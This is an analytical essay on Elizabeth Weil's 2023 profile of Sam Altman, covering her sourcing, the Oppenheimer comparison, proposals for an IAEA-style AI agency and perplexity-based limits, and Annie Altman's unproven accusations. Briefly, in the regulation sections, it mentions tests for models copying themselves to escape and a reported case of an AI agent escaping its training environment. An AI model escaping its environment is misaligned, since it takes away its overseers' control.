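# Elizabeth Weil's 2023 Profile "Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age"

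## What the profile says and how it was reported

*Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* is a long profile by the features writer Elizabeth Weil, published in New York Magazine on 25 September 2023. Its subject is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The title likens him to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, a comparison Altman had been making himself for years. The print version, titled *The Oppenheimer of Our Age*, carried a line under the headline about a man who insists his AI "could destroy civilization even as he hastens its advancement". Weil asks how safe the public should feel with Altman, since he "appears to be controlling how AI will enter our world".

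The profile appeared in September 2023, less than ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Weil reports that ChatGPT drew 100 million users in two months. Fortune (2023) put its August traffic at 1.43 billion visits and described Google, Amazon and Meta as rushing to catch up. Altman, then 38, had told a Senate hearing that he feared his industry could harm the world and that it needed regulation. Starting in May, he had toured 22 countries and met leaders including Rishi Sunak, Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, was investigating OpenAI, and the novelist Michael Chabon was leading a class action over the use of his books to train ChatGPT.

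According to her website, Weil was a writer-at-large for the New York Times Magazine and then covered California and climate for the investigative newsroom ProPublica, so she had not spent her career on technology. When ProPublica hired her, it singled out her profile of a man charged over a fatal warehouse fire in Oakland for which neither the landlords nor the city was held accountable. On the Longform podcast, she said that a reporter who asks people for vulnerable stories should "be willing to be in that conversation too", and the Altman profile reflects that approach. She writes in the first person, and when she describes the confidence that a midwestern Jewish family can give a son, she adds that she is speaking from experience.

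Weil had also written about Altman before she interviewed him. *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), published on 1 March, profiled Emily Bender, a linguist who disputes that chatbots understand language. It described Altman as so steeped in his own industry that he appeared to have "lost perspective on the world beyond". Weil's scepticism therefore predated her reporting for the September profile. That doesn't make the reporting wrong, but it matters where she interprets a gesture or a silence.

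### The reporting

The profile opens at Wisdom 2.0, a San Francisco gathering on technology and mindfulness, where Altman shared a stage with Jack Kornfield, a well-known Buddhist teacher. Kornfield (2023), in *How Will AI Impact Our World?*, dates the conversation to April 2023. He told the audience that he had known Altman for several years, they meditated together, and Altman "has a pure heart". Weil treats this praise from a friend as a character reference.

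Altman's words on that stage are easy to check because Be Here Now Network also released the talk on its podcast *Heart Wisdom with Jack Kornfield*. Weil's descriptions of the scene are weaker evidence. She writes that even the moderator "seemed confused" by Altman's presence and quotes him asking what had brought Altman there. The moderator was Soren Gordhamer, the founder of Wisdom 2.0, and his question sounds at least as much like a host's opening question as like confusion. Her account of unease in the hall is better supported, since Altman himself remarked on "a lot of nervous laughter".

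Weil interviewed Altman at OpenAI's office in late August. She also spoke to his brother Jack and to Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who had sat on OpenAI's board until that January. She visited Altman's estranged sister, Annie, on Maui, and Annie's account takes up much of the profile's second half. The rest of the biography relies on Altman's blog and tweets, podcast appearances, and earlier press, including Tad Friend's 2016 profile in The New Yorker.

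Weil quotes five critics by name: Jathan Sadowski, a technology writer and podcaster; Malcolm Harris, who wrote *Palo Alto*; Heidy Khlaaf, who evaluates safety protocols for drones and nuclear plants; Meredith Whittaker, a former Google whistleblower who is president of the messaging service Signal; and Noah Giansiracusa, who teaches mathematics and data science at Bentley University. Weil presents none of them as having worked with Altman. They are well placed to judge his public arguments and his industry, but not how he behaves in meetings.

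The people who know Altman more closely are mostly anonymous: a friend in his "inner circle", another person near it, a colleague from OpenAI's first years, a venture capitalist, and someone who knows him socially. When Weil introduces a Black entrepreneur who also withheld their name, she writes that "almost everybody in tech" she spoke to did the same "for fear of Altman's power".

That remark shows only that people in the industry believed crossing Altman could hurt them. His career makes the belief understandable. He became president of Y Combinator, a firm that trains and funds start-ups, in 2014, and during his presidency it received about 40,000 applications a year and funded a couple of hundred. But nobody in the profile describes an act of retaliation, so a reader can't tell whether the fear came from something Altman had done or from ordinary caution about a rich and well-connected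 investor. Silence also wasn't unique to his circle. In Weil's piece on Bender, a fired Google employee said that success in tech depends on "keeping your mouth shut to everything that's disturbing".

Most of what the unnamed sources say is also opinion. The friend calls Altman the most ambitious sane person they know. The venture capitalist sneers at his intelligence. The early colleague, potentially the best witness of all, offers a maxim, "Sometimes amorality is what distinguishes a winning CEO", and gives Mark Zuckerberg as an example. One anonymous claim is factual, namely that Altman jokes about becoming the world's first trillionaire. Altman disputed it and Weil printed his denial, so it remains the source's word against his.

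Weil's sourcing can establish what Altman said in public and to her, what his critics objected to, and that insiders were wary of him. But she quotes no internal document and no current employee other than Altman, so it can't establish how he ran OpenAI or whether he misled the people who worked there. By contrast, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 2026 investigation in The New Yorker drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, according to The Trichordist's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. The documents included memos in which senior colleagues accused Altman of misleading them.

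### Altman's picture of himself and of AI

Weil uses Altman's blog posts, podcasts and talks to show how he describes himself. He claims "an absolutely delusional level of self-confidence", a long view of how technology changes society, and a gift for judging risk because other people's opinions don't cloud his thinking. He says that, as a Jew, he is both optimistic and expecting the worst. He also lists his shortcomings, saying that someone else might have enjoyed the job more or brought more charisma to it, and that he is "pretty disconnected from the reality of life for most people". Weil selects these quotations and presents them in a dry tone. She ends the profile with his remark to her in August that his public persona is "only a tangential match to me".

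Altman's stated goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as the equivalent of "a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". Weil cites the phrase as an example of his tone-deafness. Miessler, in *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, noted in January 2023 that Altman had already used the co-worker definition several times. International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire* traces "median human" to a 2022 interview in which he explained more fully that AGI could do whatever you would be happy to have a remote colleague do at a computer, including learning to be a doctor or a very competent programmer.

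The fuller version requires much more than the short one, since a person of median ability does not usually become a physician, let alone both a physician and a strong programmer. Miessler made the related point that skilled professional work requires someone well above the median. Altman continued to use the term "AGI" loosely. He told Forbes, for *Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future* (2026), that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026), he said he had meant this as a spiritual statement and that several medium-sized breakthroughs were still missing.

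At Wisdom 2.0, Altman was asked what values such a system should have. He suggested gathering "as much of humanity as we can" and agreeing on the values to put in and the limits the system must never cross. Then he suggested that Kornfield could simply write ten pages on what the collective values should be. Weil reports that the audience went quiet at the first idea and grew quieter at the second. In August, Altman told her about a listener who had come to the talk worried that OpenAI would choose the values and left more worried: "You're gonna let the world make these decisions, and I don't want that."

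The listener had identified the real difficulty, which is that a global majority may want things that a particular person finds abhorrent. Altman described no rule for settling such conflicts and no way to make the result binding on OpenAI. Weil gives a small example from Munich, where Altman asked an audience whether OpenAI should release its next model, GPT-5, as open source. The crowd said yes, and he replied, "Whoa, we're definitely not going to do that". He had already decided the answer when he asked the public the question, although an enthusiastic audience isn't a global consensus and there are safety reasons for keeping a model closed.

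Altman kept returning to the idea. Confino (2024), in *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'*, reported his proposal that AI itself could poll billions of people about their values. That would solve the problem of collecting the answers, but not of combining them. By 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had named a core value themselves in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, whereas the comparison in 2023 had been with a median co-worker.

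### Investments for a changed world

Weil also infers Altman's aims from his investments. He put $375 million into Helion Energy, which is trying to generate power from nuclear fusion, and $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which hopes to add ten years to the human life span. He also conceived Worldcoin and raised $115 million for it from backers. Worldcoin scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and links each scan to a cryptocurrency wallet. Weil describes it as an answer to two problems that AI would create: how to tell humans from machines, and how to return some money to the public once companies like OpenAI have absorbed most of it.

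The investments fit a forecast that Altman had published in March 2021, "Moore's Law for Everything". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years while the price halves. Altman imagined the price of housing, food, education and everything else also halving every two years for decades. At that rate, a $320,000 house would cost $10,000 after ten years. He also warned that without new public policy most people would end up worse off.

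Sadowski reads the portfolio as a sign of Altman's character. He told Weil that Zuckerberg is content with "building a city-state to rule over", whereas Altman, like Elon Musk, takes "the imperialist approach". In Sadowski's view, Altman sees himself as a Nietzschean superhuman who "will at once create the thing that destroys us and save us from it". But the holdings alone can't establish why Altman bought them, since a man who sincerely expected cheap intelligence to transform the economy might buy the same assets out of public spirit, or for the returns. Whatever his motives, Worldcoin creates a conflict of interest, because the better OpenAI's products imitate people, the more the world needs a way to prove who is human, and Altman was involved in both businesses.

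### From open nonprofit to capped-profit company

According to Weil, OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit strongly influenced by effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good. Altman founded it with Musk, Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. They wanted to build good AI before bad people built bad AI. They promised to publish their research openly, and to help any safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first rather than compete with it. Early in 2018, Musk tried to take control, arguing that OpenAI was falling behind Google, and by February he had left.

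OpenAI needed money, so in spring 2019, with Altman now working there full time, it created a for-profit subsidiary. By summer he had raised a billion dollars from Microsoft. Altman took no equity, and OpenAI capped its investors' profits at 100 times their stake. Weil reports that many people considered the cap a matter of appearances. On a billion-dollar investment, it would take effect only after $100 billion in profit. Some employees quit. Altman's friend told Weil that the rest of Silicon Valley shrugged, and that if a politician like Elizabeth Warren complained, everyone in tech would tell her to "Go home".

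Weil writes that by 2023 OpenAI had stopped releasing its training data and source code and had "quit being very open". Those claims about conduct can be checked. Her next claim, that it had also quit working for the "maximal benefit of humanity", is a judgment, and she offers little support for it beyond the change of structure and the secrecy. A company might close its code for commercial reasons, for safety, or for both. The capped-profit arrangement has since ended. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and its foundation kept a stake of about a quarter, as Fritz recounts in *Sam Altman*.

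Weil treats the release of ChatGPT similarly. She points out that Meta had withdrawn its own model, Galactica, after three days because it could not tell truth from falsehood, while Altman released a chatbot with the same fault "and argued this was a virtue". *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, The Atlantic's profile of the same year, gives his argument at more length. He said that OpenAI could have worked in private for five more years, but that the public would then have had no time to prepare for the shock. This is an argument about safety, whether or not one accepts it, and Weil's "amorality" passage rather hides that.

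Whittaker told Weil that OpenAI and its peers are "laying claim to the creative output of millions, billions of people" and using it to build systems that undermine those people's livelihoods. She also said that the "precarious Kenyan workers" who made the systems' output polite still suffered post-traumatic stress from the task. According to Weil's article on Bender, OpenAI had contracted out the reading and tagging of the worst material on the internet, some of it to people in Kenya earning $2 an hour.

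The objection about livelihoods does not depend on copyright law, because a writer could lose income to a machine built partly from her own writing even if a court found that training on books was lawful. Weil is less careful with the legal side. She first says that OpenAI "allegedly" trained on stolen work, but later refers to "stolen data" as though the theft were established.

### The tweet on creativity

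Altman posted his own theory of creative work on Twitter on 21 July 2023, a date given in The Algorithmic Bridge's *ChatGPT Is the Perfect Creative Machine*. He wrote that everything creative is a "remix of things that happened in the past ..." the quality of the feedback loop and the number of iterations. Epsilon (ε) is the usual mathematical symbol for a very small amount, and here it seems to stand for whatever is new. Altman added that people try to maximize epsilon, but the trick is to maximize the other two.

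Giansiracusa told Weil that he had read the tweet over and over and wasn't sure how to parse it. He let C stand for the creative thing, R for the remix, Q for the quality of feedback and N for the number of iterations, and found two possible formulas: C = R + εQN, or C = (R + ε)QN. Feedback and iteration multiply only the new part, ε, in the first formula, but also multiply the borrowed material in the second. With the invented values R = 10, ε = 1, Q = 2 and N = 3, the first gives 10 + (1 × 2 × 3) = 16 and the second gives (10 + 1) × 2 × 3 = 66.

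| Change to the starting values | C = R + εQN | C = (R + ε)QN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 66 |
| Double ε | 22 | 72 |
| Double Q | 22 | 132 |
| Double N | 22 | 132 |
| Set ε to zero | 10 | 60 |

The table also suggests which formula Altman meant. His advice makes no sense under the first, because doubling epsilon helps exactly as much as doubling the feedback or the iterations. Under the second, doubling epsilon barely changes the total, while doubling either of the others doubles it. The Algorithmic Bridge also reads the tweet the second way, as a sum that feedback and iteration then develop. This reading is more likely to annoy an artist, because the remix grows from 10 to 60 even with no new contribution.

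Weil brings in "mathiness", the economist Paul Romer's word for mathematical language that misleads instead of clarifying. The ambiguity shows that the tweet is not a usable formula. The symbols add no precision, nobody has a unit for R or Q, and the plain-English version (work from what exists, get good feedback, try many times) loses nothing. But a badly punctuated post can't show that Altman meant to deceive anyone or that he can't do algebra. Weil's gloss, that he was "arguing that creativity doesn't really exist", also goes beyond what he wrote, since both formulas leave room for something new. His considered view seems to have been that machines could do creative work too. Fortune (2023) reported him saying on stage that October that people in 2014 had expected AI to handle robotic and technical jobs but never to become a great creative thinker, and that he thought the models had already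 proved them wrong.

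## The comparison with Oppenheimer and the call for an atomic-style agency

Altman himself supplied the comparison in the headline. Weil recounts in New York Magazine that he had pointed out to reporters that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday, 22 April. He had also paraphrased Oppenheimer to Cade Metz of the New York Times: "Technology happens because it's possible."

Altman seems to have had in mind a line from Oppenheimer that appears in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). Oppenheimer said that people do not find the deep things in science because they are useful; "they are found because it was possible to find them". He was talking about discoveries, such as the fact that uranium atoms split, which is true whether or not anyone approves and which another laboratory will notice if the first one misses it. But a technology needs people to pay for it, build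 it and release it, and any of them can refuse. Altman's version treats the technology as inevitable too, which makes its builder look less responsible than he is.

Oppenheimer came closer to Altman's version in 1954, when he testified before a government panel that was deciding whether he could keep his security clearance. He said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and argue about its use only after it works. But he was describing a temptation that physicists feel rather than a law of history.

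### The tweets about the film

Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened in American cinemas on 21 July 2023. Altman polled his Twitter followers on whether to see it or *Barbie*, and 83 per cent chose *Oppenheimer*. The next morning he complained that the film had failed to "inspire a generation of kids to be physicists", as he had hoped. He thought *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about the founding of Facebook, had inspired people to become start-up founders.

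Weil finds Altman's disappointment with the film odd. He had spent years likening himself to a man who, in her words, "battled shame and regret" over the bomb, so he could hardly have expected a cheerful film. His remark about *The Social Network* partly explains his reaction. That film shows Mark Zuckerberg's closest friend suing him, yet Altman believed it made young people want to start companies, so he apparently thought a dark story could still draw people into a field. Wanting that from a film about the atomic bomb is strange, but it doesn't contradict his earlier remarks.

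### How far the comparison holds

Oppenheimer was a distinguished theoretical physicist, while Altman left Stanford early and has spent his career funding and running companies. But Oppenheimer's main job at the Los Alamos laboratory was also to manage people. The bigger difference is in what each man could decide. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, and President Truman had the final say over its use. Oppenheimer could only advise on that decision, and in June 1945 he and three other physicists told the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Altman raised the money, helped set the goal and released the product. The comparison understates Altman's power, although it sounds grandiose, because he also did parts of Groves's and Truman's jobs.

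The US government also ran the Manhattan Project, spending about $2 billion on it and seeking no profit. Altman told Weil he sympathised with the view that "something like OpenAI is supposed to be a government project". By June 2023, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). Los Alamos had no investors and needed no customers, so Oppenheimer never had to weigh a delay against revenue.

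Altman comes off better than Oppenheimer on secrecy. Most people first heard of the atomic bomb after it had destroyed Hiroshima, when it was too late to object. Anyone could try ChatGPT, and critics could find its faults while it was still fairly weak. The bomb was also designed to kill, whereas a chatbot that hurts someone has usually malfunctioned or been used maliciously. In 2023 the comparison fitted the systems Altman was predicting much better than it fitted ChatGPT.

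On regret, Weil quotes the line from the Bhagavad Gita about becoming Death. Oppenheimer told NBC on camera in 1965 that the line had come to mind at the first atomic test, twenty years earlier. *American Prometheus* (2005), the biography by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin that Nolan adapted, gives a more mixed picture. It records Oppenheimer telling reporters in Tokyo in 1960 that he did not regret his part in the bomb's technical success. But he did try to prevent an arms race. In 1949 he advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and his opponents used that advice against him in the 1954 hearing, which ended his government career. By September 2023 Altman had suffered nothing comparable for his warnings and was touring the world's capitals to deliver them.

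Oppenheimer's most relevant work for Altman's purposes is the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, an American plan for international control of atomic energy that he shaped more than anyone else. He and his colleagues concluded that inspection alone would fail because, if every country owned plants that could make either fuel or bombs, inspectors would have to guess at each government's intentions. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, so that any national plant of that kind would be an obvious violation. The United States presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

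Oppenheimer had considered an inspection agency and thought it too weak. Applied to AI, his plan would take the most powerful systems away from companies like OpenAI and give them to a public body.

### The agency that Altman proposed

On 16 May 2023, Altman asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", as quoted in Perrigo's article. According to the hearing transcript, he also asked for independent audits and tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.

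Six days later he, Brockman and Sutskever extended the idea internationally in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and thought it conceivable within ten years. They wanted "something like an IAEA" to oversee any project whose capability, or use of resources such as computing power, passed a certain threshold. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make enforcement feasible. Companies could first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, then individual countries could make it law, and the international body would come last.

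They also suggested two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project that would absorb existing efforts, the option closest to Oppenheimer's plan, or everyone could agree to cap the yearly growth in capability. OpenAI wanted no licences or audits for systems below the threshold, because the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. The plan would therefore have exempted the products OpenAI was then selling.

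Weil covers the IAEA's history in one sentence, writing that the United Nations ratified it in 1957, four years after it was conceived. Her dates are about right. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. But national governments ratified the statute, not the United Nations, and the IAEA is a separate organisation that reports to the UN. Weil also omits the failed attempt of 1946. Counting from Oppenheimer's plan that year, it took eleven years to create an agency, and the IAEA did not own the dangerous plants.

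Weil describes the IAEA's mandate as working "toward international peace and prosperity". Under its statute, the agency is supposed to do this by spreading civilian nuclear technology while checking that nobody diverts its help to military use. Its inspectors gained their wide role only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from the inspections it imposes on everyone else. This is a serious problem for the analogy, because the IAEA mostly restrains countries that do not have the bomb, whereas an AI agency would have to restrain the leading companies, including OpenAI. Quartz raised more practical doubts, noting that North Korea left the agency in 1994 and that in 2019 the IAEA's own director general said budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections.

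### Did Altman want to be regulated?

Sadowski told Weil that the proposal was cynical. In his view, Altman tells governments that AI is so complex that it needs a complex, specialised agency, "knowing damn well that that agency will never get created", and so looks responsible without giving anything up. Sadowski thought Altman would also benefit if governments did create something, "because you built the DNA of it".

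Sadowski's prediction has held up so far. More than three years later, no such agency exists, though Altman has kept asking for one. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that the world may need "something like an IAEA" able to respond quickly to events (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). By July he wanted an American-led forum that would set standards and share the technology with countries and companies that followed them (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). That is close to Eisenhower's original bargain, in which countries got nuclear help in return for accepting checks. In September he argued for global standards at the UN Security Council (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, also called for global cooperation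 there (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). The same report included an objection from President Trump, and an agency would struggle to inspect American companies if the American government opposed it.

It's much harder to show that Altman knew this would happen. He might have kept asking for an agency because he was sincere or because asking did him no harm. No outcome could disprove Sadowski's argument, since he counts the absence of an agency as proof of cynicism and would count its creation as proof of regulatory capture. A better test is how OpenAI behaved when a legislature was writing rules.

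The European Union was working on AI regulation from 2021, and Perrigo obtained records of OpenAI's part in it through freedom of information requests. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told European officials they were worried that the planned AI Act would class general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would require transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although people could use it for high-risk purposes. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high risk if their text or images could pass for human work.

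The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 contained neither provision. It gave makers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so the records can't show how much OpenAI influenced the result. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused to let lawmakers turn them into a legal minimum.

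OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that the draft had changed a great deal since, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Altman's position can also be defended as consistent, because he was asking for controls on future systems far stronger than GPT-3, and someone can want strict rules for those and light ones for a model that often wrote nonsense. His conduct in May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, is harder to defend. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. Perrigo's article was three months old when Weil's profile came out, and Sadowski could have made a stronger case by citing it than by guessing what Altman knew.

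Farrow and Marantz found a similar pattern in their New Yorker investigation of April 2026. They reported that OpenAI had lobbied against rules like those Altman had endorsed, and that he had used the Manhattan Project to urge speed or caution depending on his audience. The history supports both uses. The United States built the bomb because it feared Germany would build it first, which is an argument for speed, and an arms race followed, which is an argument for caution. Altman may believe both arguments, but officials who hear only one will support different policies depending on which one they hear. The podcast episode *Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on Sam Altman's Trust Problem* advertises a discussion of his "talent for telling different audiences different things", and the memos in which colleagues accused him of deceiving them make an innocent explanation harder to accept.

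### Khlaaf's objections

Khlaaf has worked on nuclear plants, so she knows the industry Altman was holding up as a model. She told Weil that engineers can reduce a technology's risks only after defining precisely what it can do and how it can help or hurt people, an argument that does not depend on Altman's motives. Altman speaks of annihilation in general terms, but somebody might use AI to invent a superbug or launch nuclear weapons, or the AI might turn on people by itself, and each of these would need a different remedy.

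This criticism is fair to his speeches but a little unfair to his Senate testimony, in which he named a specific danger that an engineer could test for, a model copying itself to other computers. But he didn't say what result would count as passing, and OpenAI didn't put a number on its threshold. One could also answer that regulators need inspection powers to find out what the risks are. That would justify an agency that tests models, but it gives much less guidance to one that has to decide which models to license.

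Khlaaf also thinks a new agency is unnecessary, because existing regulators can deal with AI wherever people use it. Aviation authorities would cover AI in aircraft, and copyright law would cover models that companies build from copyrighted work. An aviation regulator already knows what a safe aircraft is. But one general-purpose model may draft contracts, write software and advise patients. A dozen regulators would each see a small part of what it does, and none would be responsible for the training that produced it. Some dangers also arise before anyone uses a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which it was training. No sectoral regulator would have been watching the agent, because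 it was not yet in use in any sector.

The EU now regulates both uses of AI and the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. This supports Altman's claim that powerful models need a supervisor of their own. It also supports Khlaaf's doubt that the world has to wait for a new international agency, since an existing institution took on the job. The politics are awkward for Khlaaf too, because in the European debate Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever applied AI to a risky use, and OpenAI leaned the same way in its paper on GPT-3.

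Her last argument was about trust. "If you can't even keep your system from discriminating against Black people," she asked, "how are you going to stop it from destroying humanity?" She added that AI companies have the money and engineering knowledge to reduce such harms, and said, "Electing not to do it is a choice."

Khlaaf moves between two accusations, that the companies cannot remove bias and that they choose not to, without settling which is true. If they cannot, they do not control their systems well, and their promises about much stronger ones deserve little confidence. This is the more worrying charge, and it requires no judgment of anyone's character. If they choose not to, the problem is their priorities, which a regulator could change with fines. That charge needs evidence that a company turned down a known fix, and Weil's article has none. Altman might also reply that he puts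 the larger danger first. Khlaaf's answer would be that harm compounds in engineered systems, so a small software bug can take down New York's electric grid, and a company that neglects small faults is not preparing for large ones.

### The limits proposed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence that all the leading AI companies would adopt. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin, they suggest perplexity as the common measure and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for industry-wide limits a week earlier, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

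Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If the pieces that actually came next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model gave the three correct pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

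This is more exact than anything Altman offered in 2023, but most of the scheme around it is still missing:

| | IAEA safeguards | OpenAI, May 2023 | Altman and Brockman, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity to measure | Nuclear material | Capability, or resources such as computing power | Perplexity |
| Threshold | About 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb | No figure | No figure |
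| Who checks | Agency inspectors | An international authority | Nobody named |
| Response to a breach | Report to the UN Security Council | Possible limits on deployment | None named |

The proposal does not meet Khlaaf's demand. She asked for a precise account of what a system can do and whom it can hurt, but perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a meaningful threshold because physicists know what that amount can do. Nobody has shown that a given perplexity marks the point where a model could design a virus or evade its operators. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's scores on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

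Altman and Brockman come closer to Khlaaf's standard when they write that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Loss of monitoring is a definite failure that engineers could test for, though the two men do not describe a test. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, dismissed OpenAI's whole post as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He is about right on the details, but too harsh on the principle. Amodei's own call for a "speed limit", published the same day, included figures. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These are modest promises that a company makes to itself, but an outsider with access could check whether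 it kept them.

Altman has changed his mind on one large point, and can no longer consistently say that technology happens because it's possible. In 2023 he and his co-founders wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work, because the technology was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". In 2026 he and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading company should be willing to say the same.

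## The account given by Altman's sister and the lawsuit that followed

Weil turns to Altman's family after discussing how Silicon Valley treats outsiders. A Black entrepreneur tells her that the industry treats people like them with "clear and lasting disregard". Weil then writes that families "replicate social dynamics" and that power differences "hurt and often explode". Her example is Annie Altman, who is nine years younger than Sam. Their brothers, Max and Jack, appear in his tweets, his blog and a Forbes photograph, but Annie "does not exist in Sam's public life".

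Annie told Weil that Sam had been her favourite brother. He read to her at bedtime and took portraits of her for a school project. Their father died in 2018, and her health got worse afterwards. According to New York Magazine, Sam gave her money for a while and then stopped. A year after their father's death, she left her job because of an injured tendon and asked Sam and their mother for help, but they refused. She turned to sex work, which by 2023 had supported her for three years. In 2020 Sam wrote to ask for her address so he could send her a diamond made from some of their father's ashes. Annie said each diamond cost $5,000, at a time when $300 would have bought her food.

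Sam also offered to buy her a house. Annie didn't want him to control her, and she later wrote that she would not have owned the house. Weil saw "love — and leverage" in the siblings' emails and texts, in which he encouraged Annie to get on her feet and to resume a medication she had stopped under a doctor's care. Weil quotes none of these messages, which are the only documents she mentions in her account of the dispute.

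Weil calls Sam and Annie "black-mirror opposites". He had a $27 million house in San Francisco, while she had moved more than 20 times in a year and had $1,000 in the bank. The contrast is effective, but the gap in wealth doesn't show that he did anything wrong. We learn more about him from a smaller story about Annie's podcast. All three brothers recorded an episode with her, but Sam, who had helped his brothers' careers, would not tweet a link to it. According to Annie, he and Jack said the podcast "didn't align with their businesses".

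Near the end of this part, Weil writes that Annie had been having flashbacks since 2020. Weil then reports two claims, introducing each with the words "As Annie tells her life story". The first is that Sam, their brothers and their mother withheld money that Annie's father had left her. The second is that Annie had felt special and loved when Sam read to her, but that those memories now "feel like abuse". Weil doesn't say what kind of abuse. In the statement that follows, the family says "We love Annie" and promises to "continue our best efforts to support and protect her", but doesn't address either claim.

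### Whether the material belonged in the profile

Weil had a good reason to include Annie. If Kornfield's praise is relevant to Altman's character, so is his sister's account. Altman was also asking the public to believe that people who grew rich from AI would share the money with those who lost work to it. Annie needed help that would have cost him almost nothing. Whether he gave it, and on what conditions, is some evidence of how he behaves when someone depends on him.

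But Annie's account is weak evidence about OpenAI. Relatives sometimes refuse someone money out of concern, and outsiders rarely know enough to judge. How a man treats his sister also doesn't reliably show whether he is honest with his board. Weil tells the dispute almost entirely from Annie's side. She interviewed Altman's brother Jack but doesn't quote him on why the family stopped helping Annie.

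The dispute over money and control belonged in the profile, but it needed more from the other side. The sentence about abuse is much harder to defend, because it raises a suspicion that readers can't ignore but is too vague for Altman to answer. Annie had already made a more specific accusation in public. Weil could have reported it, printed Altman's response and explained what she had been able to confirm. If she could confirm nothing, she could have said so or left the subject out.

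### How the accusations spread

On 13 November 2021, almost two years before the profile, Annie wrote on social media that she had experienced "sexual, physical, emotional, verbal, financial, and technological abuse" from her siblings, mostly from Sam. She repeated the accusation in later posts.

On 7 October 2023, twelve days after the profile came out, an anonymous new user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, published a long collection of statements by Altman's sister Annie, with a timeline. The user argued that the character of someone with so much influence over AI was a matter of public concern, but wrote that the claims were unproven and that Altman had to be considered innocent. Annie replied on Twitter that the summary was accurate except for one detail about an offer of money, though her reply does not establish whether the claims themselves are true.

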